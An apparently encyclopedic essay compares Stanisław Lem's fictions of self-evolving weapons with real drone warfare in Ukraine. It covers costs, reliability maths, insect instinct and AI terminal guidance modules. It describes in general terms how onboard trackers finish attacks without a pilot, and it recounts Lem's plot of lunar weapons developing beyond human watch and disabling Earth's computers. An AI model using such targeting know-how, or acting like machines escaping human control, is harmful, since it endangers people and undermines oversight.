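# Stanisław Lem's fictions of self-evolving weapons: "The Upside-Down Evolution" and Peace on Earth

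## Lem's two fictions and the arms race they were written in

"The Upside-Down Evolution" and *Peace on Earth* are works of fiction by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem about an arms race that humans lose control of. The first, published in German in 1983, is written as a review of an imaginary military history of the twenty-first century. In that history, weapons shrink until clouds of artificial insects have replaced soldiers and nobody can tell an act of war from bad weather. The second, a comic novel Lem finished in 1984, starts from the same history and sends the weapons to the Moon, where they go on developing with nobody watching.

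Lem (1921–2006) grew up in Lwów, then in Poland and now Lviv, Ukraine. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław*, the Nazi occupation interrupted his medical studies, and Lem, who was Jewish, survived it under false papers, working as a car mechanic and welder. Most of his family died in the Holocaust. He moved to Kraków in 1946 and became one of the most widely translated science fiction writers, best known for the novel *Solaris* (1961). His *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long speculative work without a plot, compares the evolution of technology with that of living things, a comparison he returned to in both "The Upside-Down Evolution" and *Peace on Earth*. In Academia's *Lem's Vision* (2017), the critic Jerzy Jarzębski, who wrote the commentary on Lem's collected works, recalls that Lem began with high hopes for science and grew gloomier about humankind as he aged.

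### The mock review

A mock review is a review of a book that does not exist. The reviewer summarizes the imaginary book's thesis and evidence and makes a few minor criticisms, so Lem could present a book's ideas without writing the book. He published his first collection of mock reviews, *A Perfect Vacuum*, in 1971, and a volume of introductions to unwritten books two years later.

Lem admitted that he was growing impatient with the labour of turning ideas into narrative. He gave a better reason for moving away from it in a written interview with the critic Istvan Csicsery-Ronay (1986), saying that a few characters cannot represent what happens to a whole planet, so he preferred to build models of the problems humanity was about to face. An arms race suits that treatment because it consists of budgets, prototypes and changes of doctrine over decades, and no hero lives through all of it or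 decides its course.

Some readers believed the books Lem reviewed were real. After he published "Provocation", a review of an imaginary German treatise on genocide, historians tried to order the treatise, and one person claimed to have it at home.

Lem (1983) opens *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century*, known to English readers as "The Upside-Down Evolution", with a joke about this sort of confusion. The narrator, Lem himself, has borrowed some volumes of military history published in 2105. Their owner, a Dr. R.G., apparently burned them and then died. The narrator is now the only person who knows what is coming, and he fears for his life. Keeping quiet would waste the knowledge, and a thief might find a manuscript in a bank vault, so he publishes the secret as science fiction, where it will look like the nonsense around it. He adds that he can safely admit this because nobody takes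 printed matter seriously.

He has even done a trial run in *His Master's Voice*, a novel he wrote in 1967, by planting the maxim "The thin starve before the fat lose weight." By his account, this became American policy in 1980, as a plan to outspend the enemy on arms until the enemy's economy gave way, and nobody recognized it from his novel.

The joke helps the argument because a forecaster has to explain why something will happen, whereas a man with a history book from 2105 only has to report that it did. Lem gives careful reasons for some steps, such as the unreliability of very complex machines, but none for others. Bacteria that grow computer circuits for the price of corn appear without explanation, and their recipe includes a "secret ingredient". The reader has to keep checking which steps Lem has justified. Still, he meant the piece as argument. He told Csicsery-Ronay that his mock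 reviews of those years were "entirely serious", and a 1986 New York Times review, reproduced on his official site Lem.pl, called them essays masquerading as reviews.

### Deterrence, missiles and Star Wars

Lem's imaginary history begins with the real nuclear arms race, and its logic depends on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. Between two nuclear powers, that threat depends on the ability to launch a second strike. Each side protects enough weapons, in hardened silos or submarines, to destroy the attacker even after the worst possible first strike. If both sides can do this, neither gains by attacking first. This doctrine was called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. As Lem puts it, threatening an attack could now achieve the same result as carrying it out.

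Besides warheads, deterrence requires each government to believe that the other's weapons would survive an attack. A country under attack must also know who attacked it, or it has nobody to retaliate against. In Lem's history, countries eventually can no longer tell who attacked them.

By the early 1980s new missiles had already put the survival of the weapons in doubt. A single missile could carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and the warheads had become accurate enough to threaten silos. One missile might then destroy several of the enemy's missiles on the ground, provided that it flew first. In Europe the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, and in November 1983 NATO began to station Pershing II and cruise missiles in answer. The Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks on these weapons the same month. (The treaty that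 sends the weapons to the Moon in Lem's novel is called the Geneva Agreement. He finished the book half a year after the walkout, so the name may be a jab.)

Lem opens his history with the clock on the cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose editors move its hands closer to midnight when they judge catastrophe to be nearer. He says the clock started at ten minutes to midnight, when it started at seven, but he correctly puts it at two minutes to midnight after the first hydrogen bombs. In January 1984 the editors set it to three minutes, the closest it had been since 1960.

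In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for shooting down ballistic missiles in flight, partly from space. The press called it Star Wars. Such a shield can undermine the other side's second strike, its ability to retaliate after being attacked. If the side with the shield attacked first and destroyed most of the other's missiles, even an imperfect shield might stop the few fired in return. The other side therefore has reason to build more missiles, to attack the shield, or to fire early in a crisis.

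Lem describes this kind of contest in the review as an old law of "sword and shield", though he does not name the programme. Satellites that spot a missile launch are a shield, and the killer satellite that blinds them with a laser is the next sword. He also imagines a "laser bomb", which turns part of the force of a nuclear explosion into a single ray and destroys itself in the process. American weapons scientists were then working on a roughly similar device, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. In Lem's history, big, fast, expensive weapons like these reach a dead end and something else replaces them.

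### What happens in the two works

In "The Upside-Down Evolution", the superpowers build systems so complex and fast that chance decides whether they work, while aircraft and ships become unaffordable. Computing, meanwhile, becomes almost free. Armies therefore replace people with machines, a process Lem calls unhumanization, and the machines shrink because only small things survive a nuclear blast. Engineers stop trying to copy the human mind and instead build synsects, or synthetic insects, which fight in masses called microarmies. Experts of the day call this an upside-down evolution, because life on Earth developed from small to large. Human soldiers leave the battlefield, then generals lose their posts, and eventually machines design the weapons too. Politicians come to depend on their parties' computers. Storms, droughts and cattle diseases may be attacks or accidents, and no one can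 prove which, so peace and war become the same condition. Arms talks fail because the weapons change faster than the negotiators can agree. At the end of the century the powers are forced into a new type of agreement, which the narrator declines to describe, saying only that Earth escapes one technological trap and steps into another.

*Peace on Earth*, which is about the other trap, follows Ijon Tichy, a space traveller from Lem's earlier comic stories. The nations have moved their arms race to the Moon, supervised by an international body called the Lunar Agency. According to Challenging Destiny's review, the Agency also keeps every nation ignorant of how its own weapons are developing. When the Moon falls silent and people begin to fear an invasion, the Agency sends Tichy to investigate, using robot bodies he can operate remotely. He comes home with the two halves of his brain cut apart.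 Whatever he learned may be in the half that cannot speak, so intelligence services and his own employers pursue him until he takes refuge in an asylum for millionaires. Lem tells the mission in flashbacks between these scenes. In the end, dust that Tichy has carried back from the Moon wrecks the Earth's computers and the information stored in them. Kirkus Reviews calls this a successful invasion in which the lunar weapons used Tichy, although he brings the dust home by accident.

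Early in the novel, Tichy finds in his mailbox a book on the unhumanization of weapons, subtitled *Upside-down Evolution*. Its author is named Meslant, an anagram of "Lem Stan". The text Tichy reads is a shortened version of the mock review, in places almost word for word. Lem drops most of the argument about complex nuclear systems and begins with rich countries whose young men are no longer willing to risk being shot. He also changes figures for no apparent reason. A Second World War fighter plane costs as much as thirty cars in the review and twenty in the novel, which suggests that he never meant such numbers as estimates.

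The chapter's main addition comes at the end, where Meslant names the agreement that the reviewer had withheld, which is to move the weapons to the Moon. People feel relief at first, then fear that the weapons will return. The book's remaining pages seem to be glued together. When Tichy slits them open with a knife, he learns that the history of the arms race was meant to recruit him. A hidden message asks whether he is ready to take on a burden and gives a telephone number.

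### Publication, and what Lem said he meant

The review appeared as a German booklet in 1983, titled *Waffensysteme des 21. Jahrhunderts oder The Upside Down Evolution*. Catherine S. Leach's English translation followed in 1986 in the collection *One Human Minute*, and a Polish edition came out the same year.

Lem dated the text of the novel May 1984, but it first appeared in translation, in Swedish in 1985 and in German in 1986. The German translation was published as *Der Flop* in East Germany and *Frieden auf Erden* in West Germany. The first Polish edition, of just over 100,000 copies, bears the year 1987. According to Author Wars' *Pokój na Ziemi*, a bibliographic record, the printing had ended in June 1986, which may be why the SF Encyclopedia gives the earlier year. Such delays were normal, and Lem complained to Csicsery-Ronay that a book in Poland now had to wait two or three years.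 The English translation, by Elinor Ford with Michael Kandel, appeared in 1994. The Soviet Union had been gone for almost three years, but according to Publishers Weekly's review, *Peace on Earth* (1994), the satire on the Cold War had not dated.

Lem said he had wanted to imagine two independent minds developing in one brain, and denied that he had set out to write political fiction. He read widely in the professional literature for this part of the novel, which he estimated was 80 percent science and 20 percent invention. Wojciech Orliński, who published a guide to Lem's work in 2007, reads the novel as a story that develops the ideas of the mock review, and suspects that Lem's worries about the politics of the day lay behind the plot.

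Orliński seems to be right about the weapons. Lem had already published the ideas when he finished the novel, and he copied pages of them into it. When Csicsery-Ronay asked why he had gone back to writing novels with plots, Lem included *Peace on Earth* among them and pointed to the rising hostility between East and West, Star Wars, and his "personal dilemmas as a Pole", but he added that this was just his hypothesis. He insisted that he never planned a book in advance and that his answers could easily mislead people about this. If so, he may well have started with the brain and come to the arms race later.

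Lem came upon the ending in the same unplanned way. He told Csicsery-Ronay that while writing the story he had arrived at the idea of computer programs that behave like viruses or cancers, and that he kept it although he thought it too fantastic even for satire. He then found articles in *Newsweek* and *Scientific American* on Core War, a game in which programs try to destroy one another in a computer's memory.

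### Three present-day terms

Lem had his own vocabulary for the machines in these books. Comparing them with real weapons requires defining three terms that people use to discuss such weapons today.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An ordinary fire-and-forget missile is not autonomous in this sense, because a soldier selects the tank that the missile then follows by itself. The fire-and-forget missile in Lem's history is autonomous because it looks for its own target after launch. Even a simple weapon that attacks anything with a certain engine noise would meet the definition.

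A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another, so an operator directs the group rather than each unit. A hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots are not a swarm, and neither are machines that fly fixed routes without adjusting to one another. Swarming and autonomy can occur separately, since a swarm may only take photographs and a single missile can choose its own target.

Human control means people's ability to understand, direct and stop a weapon's use of force. Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much of it a weapon should require, partly because in practice a person can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, an officer may be able to call off an attack without knowing why the machine chose that target, or may understand the machine perfectly but have only half a second to stop it.

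## Why weapons shrink: cost, complexity and survival

Armies in "The Upside-Down Evolution" end up with insect-sized weapons because large weapons become too expensive, complex ones become unreliable, and only small things survive a nuclear attack. Lem treats these as one process, although they are reasons to build rather different weapons. High cost, for example, is a reason to buy cheaper weapons, but not necessarily tiny ones.

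### Planes that nobody can afford

Lem writes that a First World War plane, made of canvas, wood and piano wire, cost about as much as a good car. By the end of the century a stealth bomber costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and planners expect the planes of the year 2000 to cost a billion each. At this rate each superpower will be able to afford 20 to 25 new planes over the next eighty years. Peace on Earth changes this to 18 to 22 planes in seventy years. Meanwhile the price of computing falls, and when the falling curve crosses the rising one, machines begin to replace soldiers.

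The American official Norman Augustine had made a similar forecast in 1979. According to *Updating Augustine's Law*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he found that the price of a new fighter had risen about tenfold every twenty years since 1910. He projected that by 2054 the whole US defence budget would buy one aircraft, which the Air Force and the Navy would each have for half the week, with the Marines getting it on the extra day in leap years.

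Prices that grow like this limit the number of planes a country can ever buy. If its budget stays flat and prices rise tenfold every twenty years, all the planes it ever buys will total about nine times the number it buys in the first year. A superpower would end up with Lem's 20 to 25 planes, starting at a billion dollars each, only if it spent just two or three billion dollars a year on aircraft, and the United States was spending many times that in the 1980s.

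Actual prices have also stayed well below Augustine's curve, as Johnstone (2022) showed in *Augustine's Law*. Johnstone reads the original chart as a fourfold rise every decade, slightly steeper than the rule above. On that trend a fighter should have cost $6.24 billion in 2019, but the actual price was about $146 million. The rule above would have given about $2.4 billion from the same starting point. Johnstone works for Lockheed, which makes the F-35, but CSIS gives a similar average price for the plane, $140 million, even though it describes the old growth as continuing. Since 1980 the price of a fighter has grown by about 4 percent a year, which is one and a half times the rate of inflation but far below the 15 percent in Augustine's chart.

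Air forces do buy fewer planes than they used to. The Pentagon planned to buy 86 fighters in fiscal year 2025, 72 percent fewer than in 1985. The Stimson Center's *Welcome to the Defense Death Spiral* (2024) points out that the United States bought 21 B-2 stealth bombers instead of the planned 132. That number happens to fall within Lem's range, but it covers only one type of plane, and the end of the Cold War contributed a good deal to the cut. Fewer planes also don't have to mean less power. On a performance index that Johnstone uses, one fighter of the generation that began in the 1970s equals about five of the first jets.

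Lem treats his two curves as independent, but cheap electronics go into expensive aircraft too. Augustine thought the trouble was that new technology makes new abilities possible, and designers cram them all into the next model. Even removing the pilot may not stop this. CSIS gives an official estimate of $25–30 million for each of the US Air Force's planned uncrewed combat aircraft, about a tenth of the price of a new fighter with a pilot. The programme they grew out of had aimed at $3 million, so the price of a "low-cost" aircraft had gone up about tenfold in eight years.

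### Drones at $400

In Ukraine, prices have behaved more as Lem expected. The typical weapon there is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft costing $300 to $400 that a pilot steers using live video from its camera, shown in a headset. According to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*, Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 of them in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025. In July 2026, *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) put expected output for the year at 6 to 7 million, while the Pentagon planned to order fewer than 200,000 by the following February. By late November, the news agency RBC-Ukraine was reporting output of 8 to 9 million (*Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*).

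President Volodymyr Zelensky's figure for drones of all kinds is 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. The state is certainly buying more. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that deliveries to the ministry were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. (That is a rise of 270 percent, and it measures purchases rather than production.)

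The available figures for Russia appear to cover mainly long-range drones, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, so they do not show which country makes more drones overall. NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* cites a Ukrainian military intelligence estimate that Russia makes 10,000 drones a month. This is consistent with the order of more than 100,000 for 2026 that Katola (2026) reports in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*. Both figures are estimates from Ukraine, Russia's enemy in the war. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia hopes to exhaust Ukraine's air defences with the drones it has ordered.

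Some individual successes closely resemble Lem's fiction. In July 2026 a $400 drone destroyed a $19 million helicopter, according to *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026). In June 2025 Ukraine attacked five Russian airbases with 117 drones that cost about $117,000 altogether. By Ukraine's count, they damaged or destroyed more than 40 aircraft, worth over $7 billion. But these examples include only successful attacks, and money spent on cheap weapons that never reach their targets is still wasted.

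CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* uses Ukrainian air force reports up to December 2024 to estimate what Russia paid for each target it hit. A Shahed cost about $35,000 and got through less than 10 percent of the time, so a hit cost roughly $350,000. The Kh-22 cruise missile, apparently the best value among the missiles, got through about 95 percent of the time and cost around $1 million per hit. Drones were the cheapest way to hit a target, but a Kh-22 carries twenty times the payload, so each pound of explosive delivered by drone cost about seven times as much.

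Shooting the drones down can cost far more than building them. A former US Air Force officer wrote in Fortune (2026) that American forces in the 2026 war with Iran sometimes fired missiles worth more than $1 million at Shaheds worth $20,000 to $50,000. Interceptors are also in short supply. Ukraine used about 700 of the most advanced Patriot interceptors, at over $3 million each, in four winter months, while Lockheed Martin made only about 600 in all of 2025.

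So Ukraine developed small interceptor drones. One of these, the Sting, costs about $2,500, which makes the defence cheaper than the attack. Interceptor drones accounted for 70 percent of the Shaheds brought down in the Kyiv region in February 2026. On one night in March, a crew of two shot down 23 Shaheds with Stings. Lem's economic argument fits this case well, since one side's cheap weapon forced the other to find a cheaper one.

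Other threats cannot be stopped cheaply. Peter Mitchell, an air defence officer, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that armies should compare the price of an interceptor with the loss it prevents, not with the price of the drone. By that measure, a $4 million missile that saves a $2.5 billion destroyer is a bargain. In October 2024 Iran fired two hundred ballistic missiles at Israel in one night, and no $2,500 drone could have stopped them. In Lem's account, massive weapons lose to small ones after a brief competition, and he compares an aircraft carrier under fire to a brontosaurus. But in April 2026 Fortune reported that the American defence budget had added a new class of battleship.

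Lem's falling curve describes the price of artificial intelligence, so it also doesn't apply to most of these drones. An FPV drone usually has a human pilot, and it was the camera, motors, battery and radio that became cheap. Ukraine was short of artillery shells and used the drones as a partial replacement for them before it replaced many soldiers.

### A million parts

Lem also distrusts complicated machines. If a system has a million elements and each malfunctions one time in a million, he writes, "a breakdown is certain". It is not. If the parts fail independently, the chance that all of them work is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

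1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

Lem seems to have assumed that an average of one failure per trial guarantees a failure in every trial. In fact, 37 percent of trials have none, another 37 percent have exactly one, and the rest have two or more. Failure soon becomes almost certain if the machine keeps running, because the chance of at least one failure over ten trials is above 99.99 percent. How much this matters depends on what counts as a trial, which Lem does not specify. If a trial is one second of operation, the system will almost certainly fail within a minute, but if it is the machine's whole life, more than a third of such machines will never fail.

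Lem is right that a system with more parts is more likely to fail. If each part fails once in a million trials, a system of ten thousand parts has a 1 percent chance of a failure in each trial, and one of a hundred thousand parts has nearly a 10 percent chance.

A failed part stops a machine only if the machine cannot work without it, so engineers try to avoid depending on any single part by installing spares. Suppose three computers each give a wrong answer independently with probability *p*, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only when at least two computers are wrong, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If each computer is wrong 1 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time.

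Lem thinks this approach leads to absurdity. He imagines a spaceship on a long voyage with perhaps fifty voting computers and "the woes typical of democracies". A more practical objection is that the computers may not fail independently. Three copies of the same faulty program will give the same wrong answer. The extra machinery can also go wrong. Lem's example is the first flight of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which NASA had to postpone in April 1981 because the backup computer was out of step with the other four.

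His remedy is to build reliable systems out of unreliable components, as living things do. The phrase echoes the title of a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann. A body repairs itself. It has a second kidney and alternative routes for the blood, and its liver can keep working with half of it gone. Control is partly central and partly local, so damage in one place need not stop the rest. Lem's microarmies take this further, because they can do without any individual synsect.

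Russia's drone raids are a crude version of the same thing. If each Shahed has one chance in ten of getting through, the chance that at least one out of *n* does so is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Ten drones give 65 percent, and twenty-eight give 95 percent, the same as a single Kh-22. Twenty-eight Shaheds also cost $980,000, which is about the price of a Kh-22. Numbers can replace quality, then, but they save no money when Russia needs to hit one particular target. (Drones do better in the CSIS comparison because twenty-eight of them would score nearly three hits on average.)

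This calculation also assumes that the drones succeed or fail independently. A large salvo can overload the defence, which helps every drone in the salvo. But identical drones share the same weaknesses, so a new jamming technique may stop a whole batch. According to Just Security, Ukrainian engineers use performance data from combat units to modify drones and return them to the front within weeks, whereas EU certification can take years.

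Lem foresaw this problem of pace. In his history, new blueprints arrive so quickly that weapons are out of date before they reach the troops, and planners would have to predict inventions a quarter of a century ahead. Johnstone found that American fighters fielded after 1990 did spend much longer in development than earlier ones. Armies in Ukraine test their drones every day, but as Lem points out, nobody can rehearse a global nuclear war, so the faults in a system built for one would first appear during the war itself.

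He overreaches when he brings in quantum physics. He writes that in a battle decided by billionths of a second, the fastest weapons are limited by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. At that timescale, ordinary heat disturbs a circuit tens of thousands of times more than the principle requires. Chance may well decide such a battle, but it would come from noise, delays and bad software.

### The dinosaurs and the insects

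Lem compares nuclear war to the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Dust darkened the sky for months, plants stopped growing and the large animals starved. Insects, he says, went from about 750,000 species to no fewer than 700,000, and bacteria were unharmed. He concludes that the more destructive a force is, the smaller a thing must be to survive it. Since the impact released about as much energy as all the world's nuclear weapons would, or more, soldiers have to become as small as ants.

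Scientists had proposed the impact only three years before Lem published this, and nobody had yet identified the crater. He guessed that the asteroid had landed in the open ocean, or near a junction of continental plates whose movement had destroyed the evidence. Geologists later identified the crater at Chicxulub, on the coast of Mexico, and *Novel Insect Leaf-Mining after the End-Cretaceous Extinction* (2014) dates the impact to 66 million years ago.

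The same paper suggests that insects suffered more than Lem supposed. The variety of insect feeding damage on fossil leaves from North Dakota fell by about 42 percent after the impact, and it stayed low across the western interior of the United States for most of the next ten million years. In 2002, Conrad Labandeira and colleagues studied more than 13,000 fossil plants from North Dakota and found the worst losses among specialists, such as larvae that tunnel through the leaves of one kind of plant. Insects with broader diets recovered.

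However, the bite marks come from one region, North Dakota, and are not a direct count of species. Sroka, Godunko and Prokop (2023), in *Fluctuation in the diversity of mayflies*, analysed 6,345 fossil records and found no peak in mayfly extinctions at the time of the impact, although mayfly fossils from the preceding period are scarce. They think small size, an ability to hide and dormant eggs probably helped insects survive such disasters. One of the mayflies' great extinctions began about 116 million years ago without an asteroid impact. The likely cause was the spread of flowering plants, which changed the chemistry of the lakes where young mayflies lived.

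Being small did help with survival, but it did not save an insect whose food plant had died out or whose lake had changed. Small weapons also depend on things outside themselves. Almost 89 percent of Ukrainian drone makers rely on Chinese components, and a drone that survived a nuclear explosion intact would still need a charged battery and, in most cases, a pilot.

Lem's rule does not follow from his own account of the dinosaurs. He has them die of hunger rather than from the blast, so their deaths are poor evidence about what size of object can withstand an explosion. Distance is the best protection against a nuclear bomb. An army that spreads out loses only the part near the explosion, whatever the size of its units, and missile submarines already rely on dispersal. Lem adds that insects tolerate radiation well, but this is largely because the cells of adult insects seldom divide, which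 does not help microchips, and radiation can ruin them.

### Cheap or tiny

The novel calls the atom bomb "the major factor" in making weapons smaller. Today's small drones have a different origin. Ukraine turned to them because it was short of shells, had less than half of Russia's military budget, and could buy cheap parts. It has no nuclear weapons and did not design its drones to survive them. Nuclear weapons may have contributed indirectly, since they are one reason NATO has not fought Russia directly and the war has remained a long conventional one, in which cheap weapons are very important.

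Lem also expected nuclear weapons to make armies disperse. Drones are having that effect in Ukraine. According to RBC-Ukraine, Russia used to attack in groups of 30 to 50 people, but the large number of drones has changed that.

Lem's argument therefore rests mainly on cost, and his point about complexity supports it, because an army with many simple weapons can tolerate the failure of most of them. Neither is a reason to build artificial insects. Once a drone costs $400, shrinking it saves little, and beyond some point a smaller machine costs more to make and carries too little explosive to be useful. Only the nuclear argument, the weakest of the three, gives a reason to make soldiers the size of ants.

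Some cheap weapons are becoming more elaborate, as Augustine might have predicted. Zelensky says Russia plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

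## Instinct instead of intelligence as the mind of a weapon

A soldier the size of an ant has room only for an ant's brain, and Lem treats this limit as an advantage. In his history, the experts of 2040 are surprised that their predecessors spent so long trying to create artificial intelligence, when 97.8 percent of jobs never needed any. The jobs needed command of the situation, skill, care and enterprise, all of which insects have. Engineers therefore build artificial instinct, meaning fixed, built-in sequences of behaviour directed at a goal. The designers decide in advance which action follows which signal, so the machine doesn't have to work out what to do. In *Peace on Earth*, a bee's intelligence is "quite sufficient" for a foot soldier.

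Lem supports this with two weaker arguments. One is that instinct appeared almost a billion years before intelligence, which he calls "clear proof that it is easier to produce". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that engineers will find sight and movement hard to copy because evolution has had so long to perfect them, while abstract reasoning is recent and comparatively easy. Moravec seems to have been right, since computers were beating chess champions long before any robot could clear a dinner table.

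Lem also says that intelligence can be a handicap in battle, because a soldier wants to live, whereas a bee will sting to defend its hive even though stinging kills it. But Lem himself calls self-preservation an instinct. Flies have it too, and an intelligent machine could do without it, so his argument supports making soldiers fearless but not making them unintelligent.

### The wasp and the cricket

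Lem's main example is a digger wasp. She finds a cricket and injects a poison that paralyses but does not kill it. She digs a burrow, leaves the cricket beside it, and goes in to check for dampness and ants. Then she drags the cricket inside, lays an egg in it and flies off to start again. The larva eats the cricket alive. Lem sees command of the situation in how she chooses and treats her victim, skill in her digging, care in her inspection, and enterprise in her doing any of it. He thinks she may have enough nerve tissue to drive a truck to a distant city or guide an intercontinental rocket.

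The same wasp was already famous for stupidity. The American engineer Dean Wooldridge, whose company had helped to run the US ballistic missile programme, described her in a 1963 book on the brain. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside her burrow, she comes out, drags it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect the burrow again. She repeats the inspection, which Lem admires as care, each time the cricket is moved, and Wooldridge wrote that this once happened forty times. He compared her routine to subroutines in a computer's memory. In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the passage widely known and coined "sphexish", from the wasp's Latin name *Sphex*, for behaviour that looks thoughtful but is mechanical.

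In *The Sphex story*, the philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its source and found that the evidence was mixed from the start. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported the experiment in 1879, did move one wasp's cricket forty times. But in another colony of the same species, the wasps began to drag the cricket straight in, some after only two or three tries. In a third place, they repeated the inspection every time. The Americans George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on three days, and each time she stopped inspecting after four to seven repeats. Wooldridge's probable source mentions the Peckhams' result immediately after the forty trials, but Wooldridge left it out.

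Jane Brockmann published a much more careful version in 1985. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to up to fifteen different spots around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times. Ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

The inspection may also be more sensible than it looks. In 1959 Walter Teschner pointed out that some digger wasps use the visit to turn around, so they cannot skip it without learning a new movement. Brockmann thought that going in again guards against prey getting stuck in the burrow. One of Teschner's wasps, nesting on a steep slope, failed six times to grab her caterpillar quickly enough. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle and braked it with her legs while she turned.

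Lem's praise is therefore better supported than the anecdote would suggest. In another species of digger wasp, the female looks after several nests at once. She inspects each one and bases the amount of food she brings, sometimes the next day, on what she found. Most people would call that care. But in Brockmann's test, 12 of 31 wasps did get stuck for as long as she continued it.

### Moving a weapon's cricket

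If Wooldridge's version is right and instinct is rigid, a weapon built on instinct works well until somebody discovers the step that traps it, and then the same trick works on every copy. In nature such traps are rarely deliberate, but an enemy will look for them. Russia has done something very much like moving the cricket by laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained that the tyres make it hard for image-recognition software to identify a plane.

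Rigid weapons do have the advantage that engineers can test them. If a weapon always does the same thing in the same circumstances, an officer can at least know what it will do in the circumstances engineers have tested.

If a hundred weapons behaved like Brockmann's wasps, about 39 would fall for the trick every time, 32 would get past it and 16 would abandon the attack. An enemy could not fool them all, but the commander using them would be unable to predict what any one would do. Fabre's colonies also suggest that a weapon that passes its tests in one place may fail them in another.

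Getting out of the loop doesn't require understanding it, either. A wasp that finally drags the cricket in presumably has no idea that an entomologist had been moving it. Her instincts can handle surprises that resemble something her ancestors often met, such as prey sliding down a slope. Truck driving, Lem's own example, has been hard to automate because of surprises that lack such precedents. Keeping a truck in its lane is fairly easy, but a driver must also handle a great many different rare events, such as a policeman waving traffic through a red light.

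The German Bundestag's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a technology assessment for members of parliament, includes this ability in its description of an autonomous weapon, which must respond purposefully to unforeseeable events in complex, changing surroundings. It found that no weapon yet met that standard. A synsect following a fixed routine might not qualify even if it killed people without human involvement. The usual definition includes such a machine because it requires only that a weapon select and attack its own targets. That seems the better test for safety, since a weapon whose routine fails can hit a bus.

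### The last few hundred metres

The closest thing to artificial instinct now in mass use is the guidance module on Ukrainian attack drones, a small onboard computer that can finish an attack without the radio link. According to StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Entrepreneur Went From Gadgets To Attack Drones*, about 90 percent of drones crash without hitting a target because jammers block the video signal or the drone flies out of radio range.

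A reporter for the news site WhoWhatWhy watched the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law test one on an old Lada. The pilot flew the drone towards the car and locked onto it, and a green marker on the screen turned red. The drone then steered itself into a dive. Just before impact, the pilot took back control so that the Lada could be used in the next test.

The computer tracks the part of the picture that the pilot marked from one frame to the next, and steers to keep it where it should be. Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* compares existing systems to the autofocus on a camera. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, calls this kind of guidance the first of five steps towards drones that fly whole missions without a pilot.

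As Lem predicted, the task needs very little intelligence. Smith writes in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that cheap single-board computers and fairly modest neural networks are enough, with more powerful Nvidia modules where necessary. Ukraine's defence ministry has more than two million hours of drone footage, with millions of labelled military objects, for training software to recognise Russian equipment. This training does roughly what evolution did for the wasp. It can fix the network's responses before the flight, so the drone need not learn anything on the way to its target.

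The modules spread quickly. *The Fourth Law*, in Ukraine's Arms Monitor, reports that the company and the drone maker Vyriy announced mass production in September 2025. According to the newsletter Trench Art, short-range drones got AI targeting on a large scale that year, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

Some of the larger drones can also navigate after losing contact by matching the terrain below, as Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026) describes. American industry pioneered the technique decades ago, and the cruise missiles NATO stationed in Europe in the year of Lem's review already used it. Researchers have borrowed from insects more directly. In 2024 Guido de Croon's group at Delft University of Technology presented a 56-gram drone that finds its way back somewhat as ants do, by tracking its movements and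 correcting errors with a few stored images. It needed less than a kilobyte of memory for a route of up to a hundred metres.

A guidance module, though, has only one of Lem's four qualities, skill. The pilot supplies enterprise by setting out to find a target, command of the situation by choosing one, and, in the Lada test, care by calling off the attack. A drone that follows a target its pilot has marked is therefore not an autonomous weapon. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls this "task-level autonomy". In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency УНН (UNN) reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* that AI still could not fully replace the operator. President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027, according to *How AI drones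 are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

### Civilians and surrender

If the pilot is removed, the weapon needs some other way to comply with the laws of war. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the principle of distinction, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to direct attacks only at military targets. A person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and nobody may attack a soldier who is clearly surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

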